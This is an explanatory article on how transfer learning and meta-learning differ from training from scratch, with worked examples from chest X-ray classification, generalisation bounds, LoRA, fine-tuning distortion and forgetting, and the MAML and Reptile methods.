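# Transfer learning and meta-learning compared with training from scratch, and what their generalisation means for safety

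## Learning one task from scratch, and what it assumes

Machine learning produces models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Traditional machine learning trains a model from scratch, starting with random numbers and adjusting them to fit data for one task. Transfer learning adapts a model already trained on something else. Meta-learning trains a model across many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples.

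The difference matters most when a model moves to a new setting. Statistical theory gives a reason to trust a model trained from scratch on more data of the same kind, but not on other data. A transferred model retains what it learned in earlier training, including anything unwanted. A meta-learned model's performance depends on how closely the new task resembles the ones it trained on.

### How a network learns from X-rays

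A hospital might train a neural network to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays, using thousands of films labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A film of 224 by 224 pixels is a grid of about 50,000 brightness values. The network multiplies these values by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. It repeats this over many layers and finally outputs a single number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability of pneumonia. Networks of this kind have millions of weights, and for a given design, the weights alone determine the output for each film.

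The network starts with random weights, so its outputs are worthless at first. Training needs a measure of how bad they are, and a loss function provides one by assigning a penalty, called the loss, to each pair of prediction and correct label. One common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Gradient descent then reduces the average loss. For each weight, the training program uses calculus to find a slope, the rate at which the average loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It moves each weight a small step against its slope, recomputes the slopes and repeats, usually with a small random batch of films at each step.

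Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained classifiers in this way on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. They cut the step size tenfold after each full pass through the data that brought no improvement on a separate set of X-rays, and stopped after three passes without improvement. Their networks started from weights already trained on photographs, so they were not strictly trained from scratch, but the rest of the procedure was standard.

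### Training loss and expected loss

A distribution describes how likely each example is to occur in a given setting. At the hospital, it covers how often each kind of X-ray turns up, and with which label. A task consists of a distribution of inputs and correct outputs, together with a way of scoring errors, which depends on the user. Seldin (2025), in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm, where a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the call-out and a missed fire costs a house worth 3 million. Missing a case of pneumonia is likewise worse than asking for a needless second reading, but two hospitals with identical patients could weigh these errors differently.

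Write h for a model, ℓ for the loss on one example, and (x, y) for a film and its label. Two averages then need to be kept apart:

- The training loss is the average over the n films in the training set, L̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).
- The expected loss is the average over the whole distribution, L(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]. Statisticians call it the risk.

The hospital cares about the expected loss but can only compute the training loss. If it chooses a model before anyone has looked at the films, and every training film is an independent draw from the distribution that future films will come from, then any future film could just as well have been in the training set. The training loss therefore equals the expected loss on average over possible training sets.

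The independence condition makes chance errors cancel as n grows. The NIH collection held 112,120 films from only 30,805 patients, more than three each on average, and another film of the same chest adds less information than a film of a new one. Zech and colleagues therefore kept all of a patient's films on one side of the split between training and test data wherever they had patient identifiers. The same-distribution condition makes the errors cancel around the right value. Ten times as many films from hospital A would give a more precise estimate of the loss there but would not improve the estimate for hospital B.

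Seldin states plainly that the results fail without these two assumptions, and gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) observed in *A theory of learning from different domains* that most machine learning research, both theoretical and empirical, assumes one fixed distribution for training and testing.

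Even when both conditions hold, the training loss makes the model look better than it is. This is because the model isn't fixed in advance, and gradient descent selects it for its low training loss. Seldin gives the example of a program that must predict, from a student's ID number, whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. If the program can represent every possible assignment of days to ID numbers, it can memorise the students in its sample and reach zero training loss. When the sample covers at most half the students, the program can only guess for the rest, and its expected error is at least one in four.

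### A guarantee for a finite set of candidates

The usual repair is to count how many models the training procedure could have chosen from. Call the set of candidates H and their number |H|. Choosing H is often the hardest part of a learning problem, as Baxter (2000) argues in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*: it has to be large enough to contain a good solution and small enough for a modest sample to identify one. Score each model by its share of wrong answers, which lies between 0 and 1. (Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the guarantee concerns the error rate even where training minimised cross-entropy.)

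The derivation takes three steps.

1. For one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, gives a probability of at most 2·exp(−2nε²) that the training error and the expected error differ by ε or more.
2. With |H| candidates, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, 2|H|·exp(−2nε²).
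3. Set that sum equal to δ, the chance of failure one is willing to accept, and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H then satisfies

|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) ).

*The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives a more general theorem that reduces to this formula when all candidates have equal weight. The inequality holds for every candidate at once, so it holds for whichever one training produces.

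Suppose the hospital has 10,000 films, a million candidate models and a tolerance of δ = 0.05. Then ln(2,000,000/0.05) is about 17.5. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000875, and the square root of that is 0.0296, or about 3 percentage points. A classifier that errs on 10% of its training films should therefore err on between 7% and 13% of new ones. The same calculation gives 1.4 points for a single model fixed in advance, so searching through a million candidates only slightly more than doubles the gap, because the number of candidates enters only through its logarithm. Halving the gap takes four times as many films.

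For real networks, the count is enormous. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. With 10,000 films, the formula limits the gap to about 33, but no error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is true but useless. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes more generally that bounds of this family can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly. One refinement gives each candidate a weight P(h) before the data arrive and replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). As *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains, the bound then depends on a solution's likelihood beforehand rather than the number of solutions.

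Practitioners usually do something simpler and hold some data back. If the hospital trains 20 networks and compares them on 10,000 films not used in training, there are only 20 candidates at that stage, and the gap is at most 1.8 points, however many weights each network has. This works only while the held-back films have not influenced the networks being compared. Developers often reuse the films over many rounds of improvement, and Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that information then leaks from the test set into training and makes the reported performance unrealistic.

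These numbers no longer apply once the distribution changes. The 3 points describe new films from the source that supplied the 10,000, and the 5% chance of failure accounts for an unlucky sample but not for a move to another hospital. When Zech and colleagues trained a network at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai films and 0.717 on films from the NIH. The score is the probability that the network ranks a random film with pneumonia above a random film without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The network scored 0.756 on films from Indiana, which was not statistically distinguishable from the Mount Sinai result, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia films, so the estimate was rough. Developers can easily miss such drops because, as *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* points out, they often test on a subset of the same population sample that they trained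 on.

### Three ways the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The original training setting is called the source, the setting of use is called the target, and inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution. The remedy depends on which part of the distribution has changed.

In what statisticians call covariate shift, the films change but a given film would still get the same label. Patients at Mount Sinai averaged 63 years of age and those at the NIH 47, so a network trained at Mount Sinai and used at the NIH would be given films of younger patients. The films can also change within one hospital. *CheXstray* (2022), which describes a system for monitoring medical-imaging models, lists new imaging protocols, software updates and replaced equipment among the causes. Covariate shift is the mildest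 kind of shift as long as the training films covered the range found in the new setting. Castro and colleagues stress that there is no guarantee a model will handle variation that was missing from training altogether. The example in *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), in which a model is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons of them, comes close to that.

**The frequency of labels** can differ between hospitals even when pneumonia looks the same. The label was positive for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films, 1.2% of the NIH films and 1.0% of the Indiana films. If that were the only difference, then by Bayes' rule a film with a 50% probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai would have a probability of about 2% at the NIH. A hospital that knows its own rate can correct for this by reweighting the training examples or the outputs.

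A difference in how common a disease is between hospitals can also corrupt what a network learns. Zech and colleagues trained a network on pooled films from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It scored 0.931 on new films from the same pool but 0.815 on films from Indiana. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone scored 0.861 on the pool, and a separate network could identify the hospital from a film more than 99.9% of the time. To test whether the networks were exploiting this, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. When the rates were equal, performance held up in Indiana, but when they differed roughly tenfold, the score rose on the pool and fell in Indiana. Testing on held-back films from the pool accurately estimated performance there, but could not show that some of that performance came from recognising the hospital.

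**The relation between input and label** can change, so that the same film would get a different label. This is called concept shift. It probably occurs across the three collections in the Zech study, because each assigned the "pneumonia" label differently. Curators in Indiana read the written reports and assigned labels by hand, the NIH labels came from a program with handcrafted language rules, and the Mount Sinai labels came from a statistical model fitted to hand-labelled reports. Labels can also change over time at a single hospital. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy opacities that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

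*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls concept shift the most severe form of shift. The network has learned answers that are wrong in the new setting, and training it on more films with the old labels reinforces them. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without recalibrating the labels, annotating at least some of the films again, or making assumptions about how the labelling changed.

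In practice, a move between hospitals tends to combine all three. Mount Sinai's patients were older, its pneumonia rate was higher, its labels had a different origin, and most of its films came from portable machines, so nobody can attribute the whole drop in performance to one cause. Bounds for changed data exist, but they need further assumptions about how source and target are related.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and safety training

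Few developers now start a large network from random weights for each new task. Pretraining is a first round of training on broad data, before anyone adapts the model to a particular use. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model's weights on a smaller, more specific dataset. Zech and colleagues pretrained their X-ray networks on ImageNet, a large database of everyday photographs, then fine-tuned them on chest X-rays. They describe this as a common practice that shortens training and can reduce overfitting, the tendency to fit chance patterns in the training sample.

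Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to behave as its developer intends. It applies mainly to models that talk with people or act for them, and it typically happens after pretraining and before release. It is usually a kind of fine-tuning, on its own distribution of examples, and it changes the same weights that any later fine-tuning will change.

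## Transfer learning: reusing a model trained on something else

Transfer learning changes the weights that training starts from. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same training loss and differ only in their initial weights. A hospital that wants to flag pneumonia on X-rays would follow four steps.

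1. **Pretrain on the source.** Someone trains a network on a large dataset such as ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The hospital usually skips this step and downloads weights that others have published.
2. **Copy the weights** into a new network of the same design.
3. **Replace the output layer if the target needs different outputs.** The ImageNet network ends in 1,000 outputs, one per category, and the hospital needs one. The new layer starts with random weights or zeros. A language model normally keeps its output layer, because it still has to give a probability for each possible next piece of text.
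4. **Train on the target data**, here the hospital's labelled films.

The layers below the output layer turn a film into a list of numbers called features. The output layer, or head, takes a weighted sum of these features. Unlike ordinary pretraining, meta-learning is designed to make step 4 easy.

### How much of the network to train

The option that takes the least compute is to freeze the copied layers and train only the head, which researchers call linear probing. ResNet-50, a common image network, has about 23.6 million weights, but a head for a yes-or-no question needs only about 2,000. However, linear probing limits the hospital to features that suited photographs. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so the features can change, but each new task produces another complete copy of the model.

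Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation as a compromise for large language models. A layer of such a model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. LoRA freezes W and adds a trainable correction, so that the layer uses

W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together they hold 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 trainable numbers, or 1 for every 256 in W. Training fewer numbers makes the correction less flexible. A condenses the 4,096 inputs to 8 sums, and B spreads those sums over the 4,096 outputs, so the correction can respond to only 8 directions in the input.

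B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. After training, a developer can add BA to W, so the model runs as fast as the original. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. When they used rank 4 and corrected only some of the matrices, the file for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

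Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends on the task. Hu and colleagues found it equal or better on several language benchmarks. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, tested harder tasks, programming and mathematics, with the 7-billion-weight model Llama 2. After training on 20 billion tokens (word fragments) of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems, and the best LoRA model, at rank 256, solved 22.4%. After training on a smaller set of programming questions with answers, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning at about 50%, but the more usual rank 16 reached only 36%. The change that full fine-tuning made to the weights had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow. Low ranks may be enough only when the target task is close to what the model has already learned.

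### What the new model reuses

The usual explanation for transfer is that early layers learn general features, such as edges and textures, that are useful for almost any image. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) measured how features change from general to specific through the layers of networks trained on ImageNet, and found that transfer helped less as the two tasks became less alike. Given this result, it is surprising that training on photographs helps with X-rays at all.

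Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested the explanation by destroying the features. They fine-tuned ImageNet networks on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick line drawings. Pretraining helped on all four, most of all on photographs, and always made training faster. They then cut the photographs, clip art and drawings into square blocks and shuffled them. Shuffling small blocks leaves no recognisable shapes but keeps every pixel value.

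On photographs and clip art, pretraining's accuracy advantage shrank as the shuffled blocks got smaller, as expected if the network had been reusing features. On line drawings, the advantage didn't decline this way. Pretrained networks also kept training at a fairly steady speed, even when single pixels were shuffled, while networks trained from scratch slowed drastically. Part of the benefit therefore doesn't come from recognising shapes. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute it to low-level statistics, meaning the overall distribution of pixel values. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) had found something similar on medical images, where random weights with the same scale as the pretrained ones, but none of their features, greatly sped up training.

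Pretraining also determines which solution the network ends up with. When Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned two networks from the same pretrained weights, the two made similar mistakes, and blending their weights produced networks that performed about as well as either. Two networks trained from scratch made different mistakes, and blending their weights gave poor results. On clip art, the weights of the fine-tuned pair were a distance of 178 apart, compared with 822 for the pair trained from scratch. Two hospitals that adapt the same published network should therefore expect their versions to make some of the same mistakes.

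### How much data pretraining saves

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the benefit in units of data. They pretrained language models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code and noted the loss. They then worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach that loss from scratch. They call this extra amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and when fine-tuning data are scarce it follows

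D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β,

where D_F is the number of characters of fine-tuning data and N is the number of weights, not counting those that encode vocabulary and position. For English to Python, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, roughly the length of a short novel, N^β is about 774 and (D_F)^α is about 9.7, so D_T is 19,000 × 774 × 9.7, or about 142 million characters. Pretraining on English was therefore equivalent to adding about 475 times as much Python as the model was fine-tuned on. Hernandez and colleagues read a ratio of about 1,000 off their measured curves for the same case, so the formula is best used for order-of-magnitude estimates.

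With these exponents, ten times as much Python raises D_T by a factor of only 1.5, so the ratio drops from 475 to about 72. A model ten times larger raises D_T by a factor of 2.4. Pretraining therefore helps most when the model is large and there is little data for the new task. The choice of pretraining data also matters. When half of it was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, which gives almost four times as much effective data in the same example.

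Hernandez and colleagues tested only one target, Python, and one family of networks, and they warned that other pairs of distributions might not follow a power law. Later work suggests that the form of the law generalises better than its constants. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fitted the same formula to heart recordings. Fine-tuning saved data on all six target tasks, but on three of them the exponent for fine-tuning data lay between 1.78 and 2.59. With an exponent above 1, the ratio of saved to actual data rises as the dataset grows, the opposite of the Python result. A hospital therefore cannot use the exponent from one domain to estimate how much data it will need in another.

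There is broader agreement that larger-scale pretraining improves performance on the target task. In *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025), the amount of pretraining data had the largest effect on target performance in image tasks, followed by model size and then, far behind, the amount of fine-tuning data. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) reports that, for particle-physics models of twelve sizes, pretraining on a suitably enriched mixture lowered the loss at every size, with larger reductions for larger models.

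### Pretrained models against models trained from scratch

Two studies from the late 2010s questioned whether pretraining improved the final result. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained networks to find and outline objects in photographs, and scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. With 118,000 training images and a normal fine-tuning schedule, the pretrained network scored 40.3 and the network trained from scratch scored 36.8. When they trained both for three times as long, the network trained from scratch reached 41.3 and the pretrained one 41.1. Pretraining had saved time on the target task but had not improved the final score. The two networks also scored about the same with 10,000 images (26.0 with pretraining, 25.9 without), but with 1,000 images the pretrained network scored 9.9 and the other 3.5. A separate search for better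 settings raised the score without pretraining only to 5.4.

Raghu and colleagues asked the same question about medical images, training networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They used the same ranking score as Zech and colleagues, written here as a percentage. With the full dataset, ImageNet pretraining raised ResNet-50 from 96.4% to 96.7%. With 5,000 images the gain was larger, from 92.2% to 94.6%, but a network about a third of the size reached 93.6% from scratch and gained only 0.3 points from pretraining. Much of the apparent benefit came from compensating for a network that was too big for the data. On chest X-rays, pretraining brought small gains for some conditions and small losses for others.

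Both studies used ImageNet, whereas current models are pretrained on far more data, often medical scans. Newer results favour pretraining more, though not uniformly. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) compared networks on retinal scans. Every pretrained model classified more than 95% of scans correctly, while models trained from scratch ranged from 88.0% to 95.6%. On the ranking score that Raghu and colleagues used, the average gap between the two groups was only 0.6 points (99.9% against 99.2%), so some of the disagreement between old and new studies may come from the choice of measure.

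The benefit of pretraining for outlining organs and tumours in three-dimensional scans depends on the target. Researchers score this task in Dice points, which measure how well the model's outline overlaps an expert's on a scale from 0 to 100. *nnFoundation* (2026) reports an average gain of 3 points over training from scratch when there are only 10 training cases, and clear gains under distribution shift. In *MedNeXt-v2* (2025), pretraining added more than 2 points on some tumours, but larger networks gained little or nothing on healthy organs. *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026) found that pretrained models converged faster than a model trained from scratch, as He and colleagues had found eight years earlier.

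*Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026), the broadest of these comparisons, tested 21 pretrained models and 2 randomly initialised ones on 14 medical tasks. One of the randomly initialised models ranked near the bottom on kidney tumours and on blood vessels in the head, but the paper's overall conclusion is the most cautious of the group, that pretraining cannot be assumed to improve every target. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) adds that the literature generally favours adapted models, but that the usual design of these comparisons limits what can be concluded from them. A hospital with a few dozen labelled scans has good reason to start from a pretrained model, but one with many thousands should train a baseline from scratch before deciding.

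### When reuse makes the result worse

Negative transfer occurs when using the source gives a higher expected loss on the target than training on target data alone. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, trace it to sources that are too loosely related to the target. It is easy to miss because an adapted model can score well and still do worse than a model trained from scratch. Developers can detect it only by training that second model for comparison, which those who fine-tune to save money rarely do.

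A mismatch between the two tasks can be enough to remove the benefit of pretraining. A network trained on ImageNet learns to name what is in a picture, but learns little about exactly where it is. When He and colleagues counted only detections that closely overlapped the true box around the object, their networks trained from scratch beat the pretrained ones by about one point.

Pretraining can also hurt performance when there is a lot of target data. Hernandez and colleagues found that their smallest models, with about a million weights, did better when trained from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters of Python. The pretrained versions never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of that size could use. They call this ossification and compare pretraining to a bad starting point from which the model struggles to recover. They did not test whether better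 training settings would have fixed it, and they thought larger models might behave differently.

*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reviews about fifty countermeasures. Some estimate how similar the source and target are before any transfer, and others try to guarantee that the result is no worse than without the source. Wang and colleagues filtered out unrelated source data, which improved all six transfer methods they tried. But this kind of filter needs the source data, and someone who downloads a pretrained model often gets only the weights.

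### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Fine-tuning can remove part of the value of even a well-chosen source. Kumar and colleagues adapted pretrained image networks to six datasets, then tested them on new images from the same distributions and on ten test sets drawn from shifted ones. For one dataset, the training data were satellite images of North America and the shifted test images showed Africa and Europe.

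| What they trained | Average accuracy, familiar data | Average accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer first, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning gained about 2 points on familiar data and lost about 7 on shifted data. A developer who tested only on familiar data would pick full fine-tuning.

The cause is how gradient descent treats directions that the training data do not cover. In a small example adapted from the paper, the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and the model computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ define a feature from pretraining and v is the new head. Pretraining has found the perfect feature, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the model only needs v = 1. In every target training example, x₂ is 0.

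If the developer trains only the head, v rises from 0 to 1 and the model is correct on all inputs. If the developer trains everything, v and b₁ rise together until their product is 1. With very small steps, v² − b₁² stays at its initial value of −1, so training ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Because x₂ is always 0 in training, the slope for b₂ is zero and b₂ stays at 1. The model fits the training data perfectly, but when x₂ varies, its output changes by only 0.79 times as much as it should, because the head adjusted to features that had changed only for familiar inputs.

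The developer can avoid this problem by training the head first. In the example, v is then already 1 when full fine-tuning begins, so the loss is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. In real networks, the features are imperfect, so some change is useful, but they need to change less when the head is already good. In one of the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, this two-stage method moved the features about a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. It also gave the best accuracy or close to it on nearly every dataset, with about the same amount of computation.

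Kumar and colleagues proved their results only for two-layer linear networks, and their proof that the remedy works also assumes perfect features. In the same experiment, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167, a much smaller contrast than in the linear theory, where some directions do not move at all. Full fine-tuning also did better than training the last layer alone on the two test sets designed to resemble the training data closely, and it can do better when the pretrained features are poor. But stopping early does not close the gap on shifted data. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose when to stop, full fine-tuning reached 61.3% and training the last layer alone reached 67.1%.

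Later support for the two-stage method comes from federated learning, in which many sites train a shared model without pooling their data. Each site can then fine-tune its own copy, but may overfit to its small dataset. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) found that starting with the last layer balanced local fit against shared knowledge better than the alternatives it tested, and traced the failures of ordinary fine-tuning to distorted features. The method has become a standard point of comparison elsewhere. *RoFt-Mol* (2025) includes it in a benchmark for models of molecules, and *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) in one for answering questions about images. *FRAMES-VQA* also covers two other ways of staying close to the pretrained model: averaging its weights with the fine-tuned ones, and adding a penalty to the loss for moving away from the pretrained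 weights.

### Forgetting earlier skills

Distortion hurts performance on the new task when conditions shift. Fine-tuning can also damage skills unrelated to the new task, because the target loss doesn't penalise losing them. Researchers call the severe form catastrophic forgetting.

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning language models on particular skills lowered their scores for general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. This loss can also make the new skill less useful. For example, a model fine-tuned on mathematics may solve a problem correctly but not follow the user's instruction to answer only in lower-case letters.

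LoRA reduces forgetting because it restricts how far the weights can move. After training on the 20 billion tokens of Python, Biderman and colleagues' LoRA model at rank 256 averaged 61.7% on tests of common sense and school science, compared with 54.5% for the fully fine-tuned model. After training on mathematics, the two methods forgot about equally at that rank, and full fine-tuning gave the better balance between learning and forgetting. LoRA only partly prevents forgetting: *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reported a substantial drop in earlier skills with plain LoRA, and recovered about 4 points by penalising departures from the original model.

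Another way to limit forgetting is to mix some of the pretraining data into the fine-tuning data. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) gives a formula that predicts how much the pretraining loss will rise, given the size of the model, the amount of fine-tuning data and the share of pretraining data in the mix. Developers can fit the formula on small models before they pay for a large run, if they have the pretraining data.

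These measurements cover only the skills that someone thought to test. *CapTrack* (2026) reviewed earlier studies of forgetting and found that most examined a small fraction of the abilities that matter in practice, and that behaviour towards users was largely unexplored. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken one such behaviour, refusing harmful requests.

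## Meta-learning: training on many tasks in order to learn new ones quickly

Pretraining often produces weights that suit later fine-tuning, but the pretraining loss doesn't measure this. Meta-learning trains for it directly, by scoring the model on how well it does each of many small tasks after learning from a few examples. This is of little use to a hospital diagnosing pneumonia from thousands of X-rays, but it might help if the hospital has only five X-rays of a rare lung disease and can build training tasks from X-rays of many other diseases.

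### Turning a dataset into tasks

Researchers usually test meta-learning on few-shot classification. In an N-way, k-shot task, the model has to tell N classes apart after training on k labelled examples of each. These N × k examples form the support set. Other examples of the same classes form the query set, and the loss on the query set measures how well the model learned the task. A 5-way, 1-shot task has five support examples, and random guessing is right 20% of the time on average.

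One dataset can supply millions of tasks. The benchmark miniImageNet contains 100 ImageNet categories with 600 small images each, and researchers commonly use 64 categories for training, 16 for tuning and 20 for the final test. There are about 7.6 million ways to choose 5 of the 64 training categories, before choosing the images. Each draw of categories, support set and query set is an episode, and training on a series of episodes is called episodic training. The test categories never appear in training, so the model can score well only by learning them from the support set.

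Episodic training has two loops. The inner loop learns one task from its support set, and the outer loop adjusts the inner loop's starting point to reduce the average query loss across tasks. Each task therefore serves as a single example does in traditional machine learning. Good results on the training tasks are evidence about a new task only if that task comes from the same distribution.

### MAML

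*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) proposed MAML, the best-known meta-learning method. MAML searches for starting weights, θ, from which a few steps of gradient descent will solve a new task. Inner steps of size α adapt the weights to one task, and outer steps of size β update θ using the results from many tasks. The method works with any model that gradient descent can train.

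1. Set θ to random numbers.
2. Draw a batch of tasks.
3. For each task i, draw a support set and compute the slope of its loss at θ.
4. Take one step against that slope to get adapted weights for the task, θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ). This is a temporary copy, and θ itself stays the same.
5. Draw a query set from the same task and compute the loss of θᵢ′ on it.
6. Add up the query losses and move the shared starting weights against the slope of the total: θ ← θ − β∇Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′), where the slope is taken with respect to θ.
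7. Discard the copies and return to step 2.

The procedure minimises

Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)),

whereas ordinary pretraining on the same tasks would minimise Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ). MAML measures the loss after the inner step and pretraining measures it before. The inner loop can also take several steps instead of one. To learn a new task after training, a developer repeats only steps 3 and 4, for as many steps as seem useful.

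Step 6 takes a lot of computation because the program must calculate how changing the starting weights would change the adapted weights, which requires the slope of a slope. First-order MAML skips this calculation by assuming that the adapted weights shift by exactly as much as the starting weights do. On 5-way, 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, it reached 48.1% accuracy, compared with 48.7% for full MAML. With five examples per class, both reached about 63%. Finn and colleagues suggest that the shortcut loses so little accuracy because common networks are almost linear over short distances.

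Fitting sine waves shows what MAML can do that pretraining cannot. Each task is a sine curve with its own height and phase, and the model must predict the whole curve from about ten points. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, point out that these curves average to zero at every point. A network pretrained on all of them at once therefore learns to output a flat line, which doesn't help it learn a new curve. A MAML-trained network also starts with a roughly flat line, but its features allow a few gradient steps to bend the line into the right curve. The network that Finn and colleagues trained could fill in half of the curve even when all the points lay in the other half of the input range.

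Finn and colleagues found something similar with simulated robots that had to run forwards in some tasks and backwards in others. MAML adapted much faster than pretraining, which sometimes did worse than starting from random weights. Meta-learning's advantage seems clearest when tasks share a structure but require conflicting answers.

### Reptile

Nichol and colleagues proposed a simpler method, Reptile. It draws a task, takes several ordinary gradient steps from θ to reach new weights θ̃, and then moves the starting weights part of the way there:

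θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ).

If ε is 0.25, the starting weights move a quarter of the distance. Reptile doesn't need a separate query set during training or second derivatives. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) notes that this saves time and memory compared with MAML.

With a single inner step, Reptile is the same as ordinary pretraining on all the tasks, because θ̃ − θ is a step against one task's slope. With several steps it is different, because earlier steps change the weights at which each later slope is computed. Nichol and colleagues approximated the average update for small inner steps and found two parts. One part lowers the average loss over all tasks, as pretraining does. The other increases the agreement between slopes computed on different batches from the same task. When two slopes agree, a step that lowers the loss on one batch also lowers it on the other, so what the model learns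 from a few examples carries over to new ones.

MAML contains the same two parts in different proportions. For two batches per task, the weight on agreement relative to the weight on average loss is 2α in MAML, α in first-order MAML and α/2 in Reptile, so Reptile is closest to pretraining.

Reptile and MAML differed little in accuracy. On 5-way, 5-shot miniImageNet, Reptile reached 66.0% and MAML 63.1%. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, Reptile did slightly worse than MAML. In these tests the network classified all the query images together, which let information leak between them. When it classified them one at a time, Reptile's score on miniImageNet fell to 62.7%. Nichol and colleagues also tried Reptile on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and got negative results.

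### An example with two tasks

*Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques* (Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn, 2023) compares the methods on a model with a single weight, x, and two tasks. The first task has the loss 1.3(x − 5)² and the second has the loss (x − 100)². Pretraining minimises the sum of the two losses, so it stops where their slopes cancel: 2.6(x − 5) + 2(x − 100) = 0, which gives x ≈ 46.3.

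Suppose the model will later take five gradient steps of size 0.1 on whichever task it receives. (These two numbers are only for illustration.) Each step on the first task multiplies the distance from 5 by 1 − 0.1 × 2.6 = 0.74, and each step on the second multiplies the distance from 100 by 0.8. After five steps, 22% of the first distance remains and 33% of the second. Because the model learns the first task faster, it can afford to start further away from it. The summed loss after adaptation is

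1.3 × 0.74¹⁰ × (x − 5)² + 0.8¹⁰ × (x − 100)²,

which is smallest at x = 64.5. MAML's objective leads to this point, and Reptile's update comes to rest at 49.0. First-order MAML would stop at 55.5, because it ignores the factors 0.74 and 0.8. The shortcut matters more here than on miniImageNet because the losses are so strongly curved.

The last two columns show the loss after five steps on two tasks that played no part in training.

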